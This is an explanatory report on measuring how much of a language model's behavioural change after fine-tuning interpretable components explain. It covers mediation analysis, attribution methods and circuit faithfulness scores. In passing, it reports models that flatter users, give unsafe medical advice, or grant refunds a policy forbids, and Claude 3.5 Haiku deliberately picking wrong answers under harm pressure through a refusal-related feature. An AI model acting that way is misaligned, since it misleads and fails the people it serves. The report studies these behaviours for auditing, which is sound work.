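# How much of a change in a model's behaviour interpretable components explain

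## What does it mean to explain part of a change in a model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Companies usually train such a model further to add skills or correct faults, and after each update it behaves somewhat differently. For example, it may refuse more requests, flatter its users more often or give worse medical advice. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, often explain such a change by pointing to a few internal parts. Showing that those parts play a role in the change does not establish how much of it they account for, and researchers report at least four different quantities as that amount.

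### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe for newcomers. Every token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which works on each position separately with a large number of small units called neurons. Both add their results to the running vector:

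vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward part

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it does all these calculations. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular text, so they change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same.

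Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a researcher can split the resulting vector at any point into the contributions of individual heads and feed-forward parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this decomposition as central to the field. However, the effects of these contributions on behaviour need not add up, because later layers process the sum nonlinearly. A head that supplies a tenth of the vector may have a tenth of the effect on the answer, nearly all of it, or none.

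In this report, a component is any internal part of a model that someone offers as an explanation. It may be an attention head, a neuron, a set of weights, or a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. Directions became popular because many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. To find better units, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A feature is one of these directions together with the inputs on which it is active. The reconstruction error is the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

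*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Texas became active, though the prompt never mentions Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Not every dictionary entry passes such a test. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that causally affect behaviour, and warn that many directions from sparse autoencoders may have no such effect.

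A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that its discoverers say carries out a task. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text. If "Mr Dursley" has appeared once and the text now reads "Mr D", the earlier head has recorded which token followed "D" before, and the later head uses that record to predict the rest of the name.

### What fine-tuning changes

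Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on a narrower set of data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, is the most common step straight after the initial training, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

Fine-tuning changes a model only slightly by several internal measures, but much more by others. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that their weights still pointed in nearly the same direction and that the pattern of neuron activity had barely changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* examined four copies of a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, each fine-tuned on a single task. The raw activations stayed stable, but the features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from them drifted sharply.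 Part of that drift may come from the autoencoder, which the researchers had trained only on the original model, so it is hard to say which measure is right.

The changes also depend on the prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fine-tuning moved activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts about its subject as on neutral prompts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of random text, and even there the difference often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning.

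### Measuring the shift

None of these internal differences is yet a change in behaviour. For that one needs a measured rate, and Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, supply the definition. Pick a behaviour and a metric B that assigns it a number, such as the percentage of prompts on which the model refuses. Run the reference model (before the update) and the updated model on the same prompts. Then:

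behavioural shift = B(updated model) − B(reference model)

They add a threshold, below which a difference does not count as a shift. In their example, a medical assistant recommends emergency help in 85% of urgent cases, then in 90% after fine-tuning, then in 20% after someone changes its instructions. With a threshold of ten percentage points, only the 70-point fall counts as a shift.

In a real version of the experiment, they also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters on bad medical advice and tested it on 93 prompts describing urgent cases. The reference model recommended urgent care in 29% of them, and the updated model's rate was lower by more than the threshold. A control model fine-tuned in the same way on correct advice showed no significant change, so the drop came from the content of the training data and not from fine-tuning itself.

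### Changing a component to see what depends on it

To connect a component with a shift, researchers change the component and measure B again. There are three common ways to do it.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. If the behaviour weakens, it depended on that component, at least under the conditions of the test.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Rai and colleagues use the prompts "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". If copying one head's activation from the France run into the Italy run makes "Paris" much more likely, that head carries something that matters for the answer. Patching also works between models. Ciaperoni and colleagues copied the activations at the third-to-last layer of their reference model into the updated model at every step of its answer. The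 urgent-care rate rose by 11.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 20.4). The same patch at an early layer made no significant difference. The late patch restored only part of the lost rate, even though it replaced the entire vector at that layer rather than just a few features. One likely reason is that the last two layers still ran on the updated weights.

A second language model also graded the safety of the answers from 1 to 5. The patch raised the average grade from 1.97 to 3.73, slightly above the reference model's 3.57. It therefore undid the whole shift in the grader's score but only part of the shift in the urgent-care rate. Any figure for how much a component explains applies to one metric B, and may not hold for a similar-sounding metric.

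Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations while it generates text. In the same experiment, the researchers found a direction that separated the two models' responses. Subtracting it from the updated model's activations made that model's advice safer without changing its weights.

The explained share is the fraction of a behavioural shift that such an intervention on the named components reproduces or removes. The rest is the unexplained remainder.

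### Four quantities under one name

The explained share is only one of the numbers that a reader may meet as "the fraction explained".

"Explain" can also refer to a model's activations, which vary across inputs. In this sense, a dictionary of features explains whatever fraction of that variance it reproduces. Calculating this fraction doesn't involve measuring the model's behaviour.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which give a different figure. An attribution graph maps, for one prompt, how influence flows from the input tokens through features to the output. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the model's activations, the graph contains an error node, which stands for the missing part and has no interpretation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes the two usual ways to measure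 how much of the influence avoids these error nodes. The replacement score is the fraction of influence from input to output that passes through features all the way. Graph completeness is the fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from features or input tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on the nodes that matter most for the output. It is more lenient, since a path with one error node still counts in part. Both scores leave the formation of attention patterns out of the total they divide by, because the graphs take those patterns as given and so cannot show why a head attended to one token and not another.

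The last is a plain count. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves which prompts qualified, and they add that even in those cases the graphs capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An auditor who compares two models may instead count how many of the known changes she found.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that researchers have used "dark matter" to mean the share of variance that a dictionary misses, the share of influence that runs through error nodes, and the share of prompts without a satisfying explanation. These are shares of different totals, so one can't be used as an estimate of another.

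An invented case shows how far apart the numbers can lie. Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a chat model on old customer-service transcripts. It then tests the model on 500 requests for refunds that its policy forbids. The reference model grants 10% of them and the updated model 60%, a shift of 50 points. An auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on the updated model, finds three features that have to do with placating angry customers, ablates them, and sees the rate fall from 60% to 40%. She also draws attribution graphs for 40 of the prompts. She can now report any of these:

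| What she measured | What she divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation variance that the features reproduce | All the variance at one layer of the updated model | 85% |
| Drop in forbidden refunds after ablating three features (20 points) | The behavioural shift (50 points) | 40% |
| Influence that never passes through an error node | All influence from input to output, averaged over the graphs | 55% |
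| Prompts whose graph gave her a satisfying explanation (12) | Prompts she studied (40) | 30% |

All four are correct, but only the 40% is about the shift. The 85% measures how well a dictionary fits one model. Most of the variance probably reflects topic and grammar, which the reference model handles similarly. The auditor could have got the same 85% from a model whose behaviour had not changed. The 55% describes how the updated model computes its answers, with no comparison to the reference model.

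The count is also odd, because it treats each change as either explained or not. Suppose the company knows that the fine-tuning changed eight behaviours, and the auditor has found a cause for the refund shift and for one other change. She may report that she has explained two of the eight changes, or 25%. The refund shift then counts as explained, although 30 of its 50 points remain unaccounted for.

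Real models show the same kind of gap. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the direction with the most variance at one point in a network had no detectable effect after the first token position, although an ordinary dictionary had used 593 features to represent it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares two models of the same generation, with about one billion and three billion parameters, on prompts that contain a cue towards some answer. The cue was almost equally easy to recover from both models' activations (R² of 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect), but it moved the smaller model's answer in 30% of cases and the larger one's in 64%. Measuring only how well the activations encode the cue would miss this difference.

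### Why an audit needs the share

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that regulators increasingly expect this sort of explanation. On their reading, the EU's AI Act, several US state laws and Chinese rules require a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system to document what changed and to trace the causes of any serious incident. They ask that explanations make "calibrated claims", which includes distinguishing correlations from evidence based on interventions. That is a sensible demand, but an auditor can meet it with a cause that an intervention has confirmed but that explains only a small part of the change.

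This happens easily, according to Barez and colleagues, because an analysis can find a genuine causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. It is then hard to tell whether the pathway is sufficient or is one of several that work together. A successful ablation does not show whether there are other pathways.

Suppose the travel company's auditor writes that the rise in forbidden refunds "is due to features for placating angry customers", and cites an ablation as evidence. She could write this if removing the features took the rate from 60% to 40%, or even from 60% to 58% if she had tested enough prompts to rule out chance. A drop to 40% would give the company a partial remedy, but a drop to 58% would give it almost none. If the company relied on her sentence without knowing that the rate had only dropped to 58%, it would suppress three features, close the investigation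 and go on granting nearly all of the refunds it wanted to stop.

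## How is the explained share of a behavioural change calculated?

The explained share is the part of the behavioural shift that comes through the named components, divided by the whole shift. The whole shift takes only two measurements, one of each model. The part that comes through the components is harder to measure, because a component's effect may differ when it acts alone and when it acts with others. Medical statisticians faced the same difficulty when they asked how much of a drug's benefit comes through one particular change in the body. Interpretability researchers have adopted their method, causal mediation analysis.

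### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the definitions that most researchers now use. Its example is a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin is the mediator, and it has its own effect on the disease. The total effect is the difference in recovery between giving the drug and withholding it. The direct effect is how much recovery would change, compared with withholding the drug, if every patient got the drug but took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is how much recovery would change if the drug were still withheld but each patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

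As Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a researcher can rerun a language model on the same text and change one thing each time. This is impossible with a real patient, who would have to be treated and untreated at once. They studied gender bias, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%. To find how much of this change ran through one neuron, they kept the nurse prompt and set that neuron to its value from the man prompt.

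For a model update, the fine-tuning takes the place of the drug and a component takes the place of the aspirin. The total effect is then the behavioural shift, and the other two are:

indirect effect = rate(reference model with the component's updated values) − rate(reference model)

direct effect = rate(updated model with the component's reference values) − rate(reference model)

Medical researchers often divide the indirect effect by the total effect and call the result the proportion mediated. The review *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* found this figure in over a third of the studies it covered.

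### Sufficiency and necessity

In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, so it makes no difference which of them one measures. Pearl proved that in general the total effect equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Undoing a change in a nonlinear system need not mirror making it, and language models are highly nonlinear. There are therefore two explained shares:

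sufficiency share = indirect effect ÷ total effect

necessity share = 1 − direct effect ÷ total effect

The sufficiency share is the fraction of the shift that appears when a researcher adds the component to the reference model. The necessity share is the fraction that disappears when she removes the component from the updated model.

*The Mediation Formula* (Pearl, 2011) uses an invented clinical trial to show how far apart the two shares can be. A drug raises the recovery rate by 46 percentage points. It also raises the proportion of patients with a certain enzyme in their blood from 40% to 75%. Without the drug, 30% of patients who have the enzyme recover, against 20% of those who don't. With the drug, the figures are 80% and 40%. The rise in the enzyme alone would add 3.5 points (35% of the 10-point difference without the drug), so the sufficiency share is 7.6%. If the drug no longer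 raised the enzyme, it would still add 32 of the 46 points. The other 14 points would be lost, so the necessity share is 30.4%. The shares differ because the enzyme mostly helps the drug to work and does little by itself.

Which share to use depends on the decision. Pearl advises anyone who wants to prevent an outcome by acting on the mediator to look at the necessity share. This applies to the travel company, which wants to know how many forbidden refunds would stop if it suppressed the three features. The sufficiency share matters more to someone who is worried that another model could acquire the same features and wants to know what effect they would have there.

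In a simple example, an update changes only two of a model's components, A and B. The model flatters its users in 10% of test conversations before the update and in 50% after it.

| Components with their updated values | Rate of flattery |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| A only | 20% |
| B only | 20% |
| Both | 50% |

Adding A to the reference model produces 10 of the 40 points, so A's sufficiency share is 25%. Removing A from the updated model leaves only B and lowers the rate from 50% to 20%, so A's necessity share is 75%. B has the same two shares. The sufficiency shares therefore sum to 50% and the necessity shares to 150%.

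The discrepancy comes from the interaction between A and B, which is 50 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 20 points. This half of the shift appears only when both components are present. Epidemiologists often treat the interaction as a separate effect, as in the four-way decomposition that *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* sets out. Others count it as part of the mediated effect. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* defines the "percentage mediated" to include the mediated interaction, which gives 75% here. The "proportion mediated", which is easily confused with it, is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, or 25% here.

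*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease jointly with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect on the disease alone, so the protein's sufficiency share is 0% and its necessity share is 100%.

Redundancy has the opposite result. Suppose the rate of flattery rises to 50% with A alone, with B alone, or with both together. Each component then has a sufficiency share of 100% and a necessity share of 0%. An auditor who ablates one component at a time will see no change and may conclude that neither matters, although removing both would undo the entire shift.

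Vig and colleagues found strong interaction among neurons and very little among attention heads. In the small version of GPT-2, the effects of the individual neurons summed to 4.0, while setting all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. In the largest version, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3%. Some of the gap for neurons may come from the metric, which was a ratio of two probabilities. Two independent changes that each double a ratio will together quadruple it, which looks like interaction when effects are added. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other metrics.

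Interpretability papers often leave it unclear which share they are reporting. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) define a component's importance as the effect of patching its activation from an altered prompt into a normal run. They note that several popular tools do the reverse and restore the normal activation in an altered run. For a given change, one direction measures sufficiency and the other necessity. They also found that a component's exact effect varies widely between prompts of the same kind. It is therefore best to calculate a share from rates averaged over all prompts, because averaging a separate share for each prompt would mean dividing by zero wherever the update changed nothing.

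Many researchers ablate a component to zero or to an average instead of restoring its reference value. The travel company's auditor got her 40% this way. Ablation gives the necessity share only if the reference model hardly activates the component on those prompts. Otherwise it also removes activation that was there before the update.

### Dividing the interaction

With two components, an auditor can report the interaction separately, for example as 25% from A, 25% from B and 50% from the two together. With 20 components, there are 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. To give each component a single number, she needs a rule for dividing the interactions among the components.

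The best-known rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for players who earn more together than apart to share their winnings. The method is to add the players one at a time, note how much the total rises when each one joins, and average each player's increases over every possible order. If A adds 10 points when it joins first and 30 when it joins second, its Shapley value is the average, 20 points, or 50% of the shift. With two components, the Shapley share is halfway between the sufficiency and necessity shares. With more, it also reflects what a component adds to every subset of the others between none and all of them.

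Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the values sum to the total, interchangeable players get equal amounts, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the values for two games played together are the sums of the values for each. These are good reasons to divide winnings this way, but the auditor needs to predict what happens when she removes A from the updated model. Removing A cuts the rate by 30 points, not 20.

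A Shapley share also depends on which components are on the list. In the redundant case, A and B get 50% each. If a third component is found to have the same effect, A's share falls to 33%, though A hasn't changed. The shares add up to the whole shift only if the list covers everything the update altered, so an auditor who has found a few features must include "everything else" as another player. If she groups her features into one player and everything else into a second, half of the interaction between the two will count as explained.

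Analysis of variance (ANOVA) instead divides the variance in behaviour among the components and their interactions. The mathematician Ilya Sobol developed a version for functions of many inputs. If A and B each take their reference or updated value at random, independently and with equal probability, the rate of flattery has a mean of 25% and a variance of 225 squared percentage points. The rate averages 35% when A has its updated value and 15% when it does not. These averages are each 10 points from the mean, so A alone accounts for a variance of 10² = 100. B alone accounts for another 100, and the interaction for the remaining 25. A's first-order Sobol index is therefore 100/225, or 44%. Its total index, which also includes every interaction that involves A, is 125/225, or 56%.

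These figures assume that the components switch independently, but the update switches both together. The figures also depend on the chosen probabilities. If A had its updated value 90% of the time, its first-order index would drop from 44% to 15%. Because the effects are squared, the interaction makes up only 11% of the variance, although it makes up half of the shift. Squaring also removes the sign, so a component that reduces flattery counts in the same way as one that increases it. Sobol indices are useful for finding which of many components make a behaviour vary, but they do not give a component's share of the difference between two particular models.

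| Measure | A's share when A and B reinforce each other | A's share when either suffices | Treatment of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency share | 25% | 100% | Leaves it out |
| Necessity share | 75% | 0% | Counts all of it towards A |
| Shapley share | 50% | 50% | Splits it equally |
| First-order Sobol index | 44% | 33% | Leaves it out, after squaring |
| Total Sobol index | 56% | 67% | Counts all of it towards A, after squaring |

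### Contributions that add up

The Shapley value is an additive attribution: the contributions sum to the difference in output. Exact Shapley values take too many runs for a large network, and a common alternative is integrated gradients. This method moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and credits each variable with the change in output that its own movement causes along the way:

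contribution of a variable = (its actual value − its baseline value) × (average slope of the output in that variable along the line)

The contributions always sum to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. Researchers can apply the same formula to internal activations. Suppose that A and B in the flattery example have strengths a and b, which can each take any value from 0 to 1, and that the rate is 10 + 10a + 10b + 20ab. The integrated gradients contribution of each component is then 20 points, the same as its Shapley value.

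A different path would divide the points differently. If A moves all the way first and B follows, A gets 10 points and B gets 30, and the total is still 40. An auditor could divide the 40 points equally among all the neurons in the model, and the shares would still add up. In the redundant case, integrated gradients also gives A 20 points, yet removing A changes nothing. A sum of 100% is therefore no evidence that the individual figures are causal effects.

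Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a stronger result about methods whose contributions add up in this way and which are also linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both meet these conditions. For any moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, these methods can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves.

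This can happen even with a single feature. Suppose the rate of flattery is 10% when the feature is off, 70% at half strength and 50% at full strength. An additive method credits the feature with all 40 points of the shift between off and full strength. An engineer who then halves the feature's strength to reduce flattery will raise the rate from 50% to 70%. Once the task is defined concretely, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, running the model many times can work better than a complex attribution method. For the explained share, this means restoring the component and measuring the rate again.

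Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, extend attribution from one model to two. They calculate how much each input variable contributes to the output of the old model and of the new one, and subtract. They then check how well these differences account for the change in output:

conservation error = average over inputs of | sum of the differences in contributions − difference in output |

Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 pairs of classical models, such as random forests and support vector machines, on three small datasets. They measured contributions by occlusion, which replaces one variable at a time with a typical value and records how far the output falls. Occlusion counts an interaction once for every variable involved. In the flattery example, it would give A and B 30 points each, a total of 60 points for a shift of 40. Hemmat and Fatemi therefore don't expect the error to be zero, and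 use it as a warning sign.

Five of the pairs had an error of zero, but there was nothing to explain in these pairs because the output had not changed. In one, for example, only the algorithm for finding the same nearest neighbours was different. Changing the kernel of a support vector machine (the function it uses to compare data points) on breast cancer data was more informative. The size of the change in attributions correlated almost perfectly (0.998) with the size of the change in output, yet the conservation error was about 6.6, in units of the model's score. The attributions showed on which inputs the output had changed most, but the changes in attributions did not add up to the change in output.

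Integrated gradients would remove the double counting but would not explain any change in the model's output at the baseline. For each model, the contributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline, so the differences in contributions between the two models sum to the change in output minus the change at the baseline. If an update raised the output by the same amount on every input, including the baseline, every difference in contributions would be zero and the method would explain none of the change.

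### When the ratio misleads

Even a correctly measured effect can produce a meaningless share, for instance when components change the behaviour in opposite directions. *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (Sium, Shafee and colleagues, 2026) gives the real example of a programme to discourage steroid use among high school football players. Overall, it lowered their intention to use steroids by 0.139 on the study's scale. However, it also gave them more reasons for using steroids, and this pathway raised their intention by 0.042. The proportion mediated is 0.042 ÷ (−0.139), or −30%, which is not a valid proportion because it is negative.

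The problem gets worse as the total effect approaches zero. In one simulation, a direct effect of 0.40 and an indirect effect of −0.38 left a total effect of 0.02, so the true proportion mediated was −1,900%. Across 10,000 simulated datasets of 500 observations each, the estimates ranged from below −1,300,000% to above 2,400,000%.

The same could happen in an audit. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's refusal rate by 30 points through one component and lowers it by 26 points through another, for a net shift of 4 points. Under the ten-point threshold that Ciaperoni and colleagues used in their example, this would not count as a shift, and the auditor would miss two large changes. If she divided each component's effect by the net shift anyway, she would report shares of 750% and −650%.

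Sium and colleagues suggest two other figures for such cases:

mediated magnitude share = |indirect effect| ÷ (|direct effect| + |indirect effect|)

degree of suppression = 1 − |total effect| ÷ (|direct effect| + |indirect effect|)

Both measures always lie between 0 and 1. For the steroid programme they are 0.19 and 0.38. The pathway through reasons therefore made up 19% of the combined size of the direct and indirect effects, ignoring their signs, and 38% of that combined size cancelled out. Both measures are useful alongside the explained share, but the first can't replace it because it doesn't show that the pathway worked against the programme. Both formulas also assume that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, which rules out a large interaction.

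A share can exceed 100% without any opposing component if the intervention overshoots. The late patch that Ciaperoni and colleagues applied to their medical model overshot, and its share works out at 110% when measured by the average safety grade.

The explained share also depends on the scale used to measure behaviour. Researchers often convert a probability p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, A's sufficiency share in the flattery example is 37% instead of 25% and its necessity share is 63% instead of 75%, so part of the interaction came from using the probability scale.

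Pearl analyses a similar case, in which a treatment acts on a hidden score both directly and through a mediator, and the outcome occurs when the score passes a threshold. The mediator always accounts for one third of the change in log-odds. His formulas give the mediator a sufficiency share in probability of 28% and a necessity share of 39% if the outcome starts at a probability of about 12%. If it starts at about 88%, the sufficiency share is 40% and the necessity share is 27%. The shares differ because a rare outcome often needs both the direct and the mediated effect to reach the threshold, while either is usually enough for a common one. A company that wants to know how many forbidden refunds it can prevent should use probabilities. Log-odds may suit a researcher who wants to know whether two components interact inside the network, since they are closer to what the model computes before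 it converts its output into probabilities.

Papers should report the effect in points alongside the share, whatever the scale. "Ablating these features lowers the rate by 20 of the 50 points" gives the same share as "40%" and also lets readers see whether the denominator was large enough to divide by. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* similarly recommends reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval instead of the proportion when effects are small, pathways oppose each other or there are fewer than 500 participants.

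### A worked case: wrong answers under harm pressure

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results from November of that year, contains the numbers for a real calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions in a test with two options per question. When the researchers added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

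The model had not lost track of the right answer. In 93% of cases a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. Normally, certain attention heads use this feature to find the correct option and carry its letter forward. Under harm pressure, a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" interacts with features for harmful content and lowers the attention these heads pay to the correct option. When the researchers subtracted the refuse-and-redirect feature, accuracy rose to 93%. The explained share is

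(93 − 48.1) ÷ (100 − 48.1) = 44.9 ÷ 51.9 ≈ 87%

This is a necessity share, or close to one, because the researchers removed the feature in the condition where the behaviour had changed. They report no test of sufficiency, which would mean adding the feature to harmless questions and seeing whether accuracy falls. They also don't say whether they returned the feature to its level on harmless questions, as Pearl's definition requires. Steering can push a feature well below that level, in which case some of the recovery may come from overcorrection. The share can't be calculated in log-odds here, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

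A second intervention strengthened a harm-detection feature on the wrong option, to make the model treat that option as the more harmful one. This raised accuracy to 81%, recovering 63% of the drop. The two shares can sum to 150% because both interventions act on the same interaction in the same attention heads. But the 63% does not measure how much of the drop the feature caused, because the intervention adds activation that harm pressure had not produced. The natural test of whether the feature is necessary is to weaken it on the correct option, and doing so did not reliably restore the right answer. The researchers suggest that several harm-related features may contribute to the effect. They also found that reconstruction error interacts with the refuse-and-redirect feature in ways they have not fully characterised.

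Most importantly for an audit of an update, the 87% applies to a change of prompt. The researchers compared one model with itself under two framings of the same questions. They also ran the base model, the version from before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant, and it scored 100% even with the harmful sentences. Training therefore also shifted behaviour on the harmful prompts, from 100% to 48.1%. This shift has the same endpoints as the one between prompts, so the same division gives 87% again.

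The feature may not explain 87% of what training changed, because the base model may already activate it just as strongly on these prompts. In that case, training changed something else, such as how the attention heads respond to the feature. Restoring the feature to its base-model value would then have no effect, so its necessity share for the training shift would be 0%, even though subtracting it recovers most of the lost accuracy. Anthropic lists as an open question whether training created this mechanism or extended one that the base model already had. To find the feature's share of the training shift, someone would have to measure its activation in the base model on the same 129 prompts, set it to those values in the trained model and count the correct answers again.

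## What do faithfulness and completeness scores for circuits measure?

Faithfulness and completeness are the versions of the sufficiency and necessity shares used in circuit research. Faithfulness measures how much of a model's performance on a task a circuit achieves on its own. Completeness measures whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Both scores concern a single model, so they divide by the whole behaviour, whereas the explained share divides by the change in behaviour between two models.

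### The first tests

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out the tests that later work builds on. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary", the indirect object. Their metric was the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

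They traced this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of the heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues then checked the circuit against three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone should perform about as well as the full model.
- Completeness: if one removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform alike, whichever heads one picks.
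- Minimality: every head in the circuit should make a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone.

For the first test, the researchers replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This figure covers only attention heads, because the feed-forward layers kept running throughout. When they removed every feed-forward layer after the first, the model could not do the task at all.

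Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed the three name movers from the model. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had started to copy the name instead. They added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit and tested it for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model. When they removed heads at random, or one functional group at a time, the two logit differences stayed close. When they chose heads one by one to widen the gap, they found sets whose removal left the two up to 3.09 apart. That is nearly as large as the gap between the intact model and one with no preference for either name.

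All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. It also left out two heads that make the right answer less likely, which probably raised its score. Ranking the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have put the one with more missing parts first.

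Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in the same year, is a stricter test because it checks claims about what each component computes, not just which components matter. Suppose a researcher believes that a head tracks only the position of the repeated name. She replaces its activation with one from a random sentence in which the repeated name has the same position, and makes the corresponding swap for every other part of her explanation. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well with all these swaps made at once.

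### The formulas in use today

Researchers now usually correct both scores for what is left when they ablate everything. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define them as:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)

completeness = (model without the circuit − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)

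Each term is the average of a metric such as the logit difference. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since nothing should remain of the behaviour once the circuit is gone. (Graph completeness, the score for attribution graphs, is a different quantity and is best when high.)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 1.0 with everything ablated, 3.4 with only the circuit intact and 2.2 with only the circuit removed. Faithfulness is then 2.4 ÷ 3.0 = 0.8 and completeness is 1.2 ÷ 3.0 = 0.4. The circuit can produce 80% of the behaviour, but removing it destroys only 60%. Faithfulness corresponds to a sufficiency share, and one minus completeness corresponds to a necessity share.

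An auditor would use the same formulas to calculate how much of a behavioural shift a circuit explains, but substitute the updated model for the full model and the reference model for the fully ablated one. Without that substitution, a circuit can score highly while explaining little of the update. For example, a circuit for granting refunds in the travel company's updated model might have a faithfulness of 0.95 and consist mostly of heads that process the customer's request. If those heads work the same way in the reference model, restoring them to their reference values would not prevent any forbidden refunds.

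### Scoring a method at every circuit size

A circuit's faithfulness depends on its size, and researchers choose the size more or less arbitrarily. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It plots faithfulness against size and calculates two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and 0 is best.

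The CPR and CMD differ when a circuit outperforms the full model. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, the CPR would be 1.0, the same as for circuits that matched the model at every size. The CMD would be 0.5, because the two errors add up instead of cancelling.

Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two purposes. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, and others wanted to find every component that affects the outcome, including those that hurt its performance. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

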